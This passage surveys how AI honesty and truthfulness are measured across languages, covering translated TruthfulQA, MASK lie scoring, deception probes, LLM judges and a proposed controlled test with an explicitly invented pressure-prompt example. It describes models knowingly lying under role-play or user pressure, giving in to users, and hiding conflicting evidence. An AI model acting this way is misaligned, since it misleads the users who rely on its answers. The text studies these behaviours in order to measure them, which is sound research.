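When Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to translate the question into English and reason in English before replying, the rate at which they abandoned right answers fell by 16 to 34 percentage points. Comparisons between languages therefore need to use the same reasoning settings for every language.

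### Truthfulness tests beyond English

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the idea that chameleons change colour to match any background. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had it professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and tested six base models and their chat versions. They scored each model by the probabilities it gave to listed true and false answers, and also had a language model judge the answers it wrote itself.

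| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, listed answers | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Chat models, written answers | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Base models, written answers | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base models, informative replies | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

When chat models choose from a list of answers, only Basque stands out from the other languages. Truthfulness falls steadily from English to Basque when models write their own answers, and this result agrees better with human ratings than the multiple-choice result does.

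The base models seem more truthful in Galician than in English, largely because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful and the base models gave such replies more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. People who rated 100 answers from the base version of Llama 3 70B judged 58% truthful in Spanish and 36% in English. But only 67% of the Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% of the English ones. If all the uninformative answers counted as truthful, 25% of the answers in Spanish and 34% in English were both truthful and informative.

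A reply of "I have no comment" isn't good evidence that a model is expressing uncertainty. The sample answers in the prompt included that phrase, so a base model might have copied it. A model that declines questions at random also looks as cautious as one that declines only those it can't answer correctly.

The results for African languages are similar to those for Basque. For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2026) had people translate TruthfulQA questions and a set of science questions into six African languages. All the models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview from 2024, did better in English. *Uhura* concludes that models are more likely to make false claims in these African languages. That is a serious problem for users, but the tests measure accuracy rather than honesty, because they don't show whether a model that answered falsely knew the right answer.

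### Lies against a model's own belief

Researchers could test a model's honesty in other languages by repeating the MASK benchmark in them, but there seems to be no published version outside English. Translating it wouldn't be enough, because when a model has no consistent belief about an item, MASK doesn't count its statement as a lie but still includes the item in the total. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs about 90% of the items in English and 50% in Swahili, and lies on 40% of those items in each language. Its lie rate would be 36% in English and 20% in Swahili, and it would look more honest in Swahili only because it has consistent beliefs about fewer items.

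Another approach is to look for signs of lying inside the model. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on English examples in which a small model either answered truthfully or knowingly gave a false answer. The probe separated lies from true answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German (AUROC of 1.0 in each).

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the lies were about simple facts, such as capital cities, and the model was following a role-play prompt that instructed it to lie. Nyoma warns that, in similar tests across subjects, the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play prompt instead of deception. The same could be true across languages if the translated prompts all presented the task as a game. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of MASK because it may not lead to real deceit.

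*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that internal signals of truth are reliable mainly when a model recalls a fact, and break down when it has to work out intermediate results. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), detectors trained on English did much worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, though training on all five languages recovered most of the lost performance. If a probe trained on English finds no lies in Bengali, the reason may therefore be that the probe doesn't work in that language.

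### Admitting doubt

A model can also mislead users without saying anything it believes to be false, by giving one answer when its evidence supports two. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences, usually in different languages, in a collection of news articles. In one sentence, the original singer of an invented band might be John Delcroft, and in the other, John Ashwren. They then asked 12 models for the singer's name.

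The models almost never mentioned both names. Even with only about 1,000 words to read, no model did so in more than 23 of 2,400 attempts, and GPT-5.2 never did. The researchers had asked for "only the full name", which discourages mentioning a conflict, but even without that instruction the models left most conflicts unmentioned.

Östling and Kurfalı tested whether language affected which name a model chose by swapping the languages of the two sentences and leaving everything else in place. If the model then switched to the other name, its choice depended on the language; otherwise, something else determined it. Most models tended to ignore the Russian sentence, and models generally favoured the sentence in the language of the prompt. Someone asking in Turkish could therefore get a different confident answer from someone asking in German about the same documents.

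### Translations, judges and missing ability

Translation errors can look like differences in a model's behaviour. For *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), three native speakers checked each of GPT-4's translations of TruthfulQA into eight languages. They accepted 96.4%, and the researchers corrected the rest. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that average truthfulness was almost the same on professional and machine translations. But the verdict changed for about 100 of the 817 answers, in both directions, often after a change of a single synonym. So it can be safe to compare average scores even when it isn't safe to compare results for single questions.

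Even a perfect translation of TruthfulQA can be an unfair test, because 529 of its questions depend on a time or place, often the United States. For example, one is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and a model may be less likely to have read about that in Basque.

Many tests rely on another model to mark the answers, and this adds errors of its own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven models to choose the better of two answers to exam questions, one right and one wrong. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, the researchers measured the preference for English as

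$$\text{preference}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{English answer right}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{other answer right}}$$

Suppose a judge picks the right answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili. The judge has a 20-point preference for English, which its average accuracy of 80% would not show. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, some still preferred English answers and others preferred answers in that language. Judges also tend to favour text that is more predictable to them, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that this explained only part of the language preference.

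A judge that marks one language at a time can't favour English in this way, but it may miss more errors in some languages. In *Multi-Hall-SA* (2026), four models detected up to 23.6% fewer invented claims in South African languages than in English. If a model lies 40% of the time in two languages, and the judge misses 5% of the lies in the first and 25% in the second, the measured rates are 38% and 30%, so the model looks more honest in the second language. Calvo Figueras and colleagues reduced this problem by training their judge on translated examples. Its agreement with people in Basque was 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.20 for an older judge trained only on English.

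A model can also appear unbiased in a language because it understands that language poorly. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked models which of several descriptions most people would consider typical, and counted how often the models chose a stereotype. On new items written for each language, four models chose the stereotype 0% of the time in Swahili and 0% to 6% in Yoruba. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that the models understood these languages too poorly to show any bias.

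The warning is sound, but their data don't support this explanation well. The models also scored only 3% to 16% on the new English items, and scored higher in Hausa (16% to 25%) than in English. On translated items, they chose the stereotype about as often in Swahili as in English. A model that understood nothing and guessed among three options would choose the stereotype about a third of the time, rather than never. Something about the new Swahili items may have made the models less likely to choose the stereotype. A few questions with obvious answers would show whether a model can do the task at all.

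A score without a sign can make opposite errors look equal. The expected calibration error is the same for a model that is 10 points too confident in Spanish and 10 points too doubtful in Korean. Similarly, a sycophancy score that counts every changed answer doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. A sign helps only if it tracks the bias being measured, and the sign of Skew doesn't track optimism.

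### A test with controls

A better test would measure knowledge, honesty and doubt separately, using the same items in every language. Native speakers of several languages would each write some of the questions, so that English isn't always the original. Others would translate them, check the meaning, and rate how forceful each pressure prompt sounds. Half the facts could be universal, and the rest divided evenly among the countries where people speak the languages.

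For example, in the pressure prompt for the question about Australia's capital, a travel agent who sells tours of Sydney asks for a brochure line and says customers book more readily if they think Sydney is the capital. In a mirror version, the agent sells tours of Canberra and wants the brochure to call Canberra the capital. The model answers each version 20 times in each language, in separate conversations. These results are invented.

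| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the prompt gives the answer: says Canberra | 20 | 20 |
| Neutral question: says Canberra | 20 | 11 |
| Neutral request to answer again: changes its answer | 0 | 7 |
| Pressure towards Sydney: says Sydney | 6 | 13 |
| Pressure towards Canberra: says Canberra | 20 | 15 |
| Average stated chance that the capital is Canberra | 97% | 58% |

Pressure to answer Sydney reduced the model's Canberra answers from 20 to 14 in English and from 11 to about 7 in Swahili. These drops, 30% and 36%, are too close to tell apart with so few runs. Counting every Sydney answer under pressure as dishonest would give rates of 30% in English and 65% in Swahili, but the model also said Sydney in 9 of the 20 neutral Swahili runs.

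The other rows show what went wrong in Swahili. The model can read the language, since it found the answer in the passage every time, but it doesn't reliably recall the fact and often changes its answer when nobody has pressed it. The agent's wishes shifted its results by four answers in either direction, as one might expect when a model is unsure. It also acknowledged its doubt, stating 58% confidence when 55% of its neutral answers were right.

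The model lied six times in English by contradicting a firm belief, but in Swahili it had no stable belief to contradict. If it had instead said Sydney in all 20 neutral runs and put the chance of Canberra at 5%, calling Sydney the capital in the brochure would have been an honest but overconfident mistake.

To compare lying across many items, researchers should use only those on which the model has a stable belief in both languages. For language $L$, the rate is then

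$$\text{lie rate}_L=\frac{\text{shared items on which the model contradicts its belief in } L}{\text{all shared items}}$$

This removes the false advantage a model gets under MASK's scoring when it lacks knowledge. The belief has to be the one the model holds in the language being tested, even if it holds a different one in English. Items with unstable beliefs would still count towards accuracy and admitted doubt. Researchers should subtract the answer changes that follow a neutral request, then report changes towards the user's view separately from changes away from it.

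A program can mark one-word answers without a judge. For longer texts such as the brochure line, researchers could first give the judge sentences in each language that clearly name one city or the other, and measure how often it misreads them. People would also need to check a sample of real answers in every language, not just English and one other.

With 400 shared items and a lie rate of about 30%, the margin of error in each language is about 4.5 percentage points. If the model has stable beliefs about nearly all the items in English but only half in Swahili, the researchers would need to start with about 800 items to end up with 400 shared ones.
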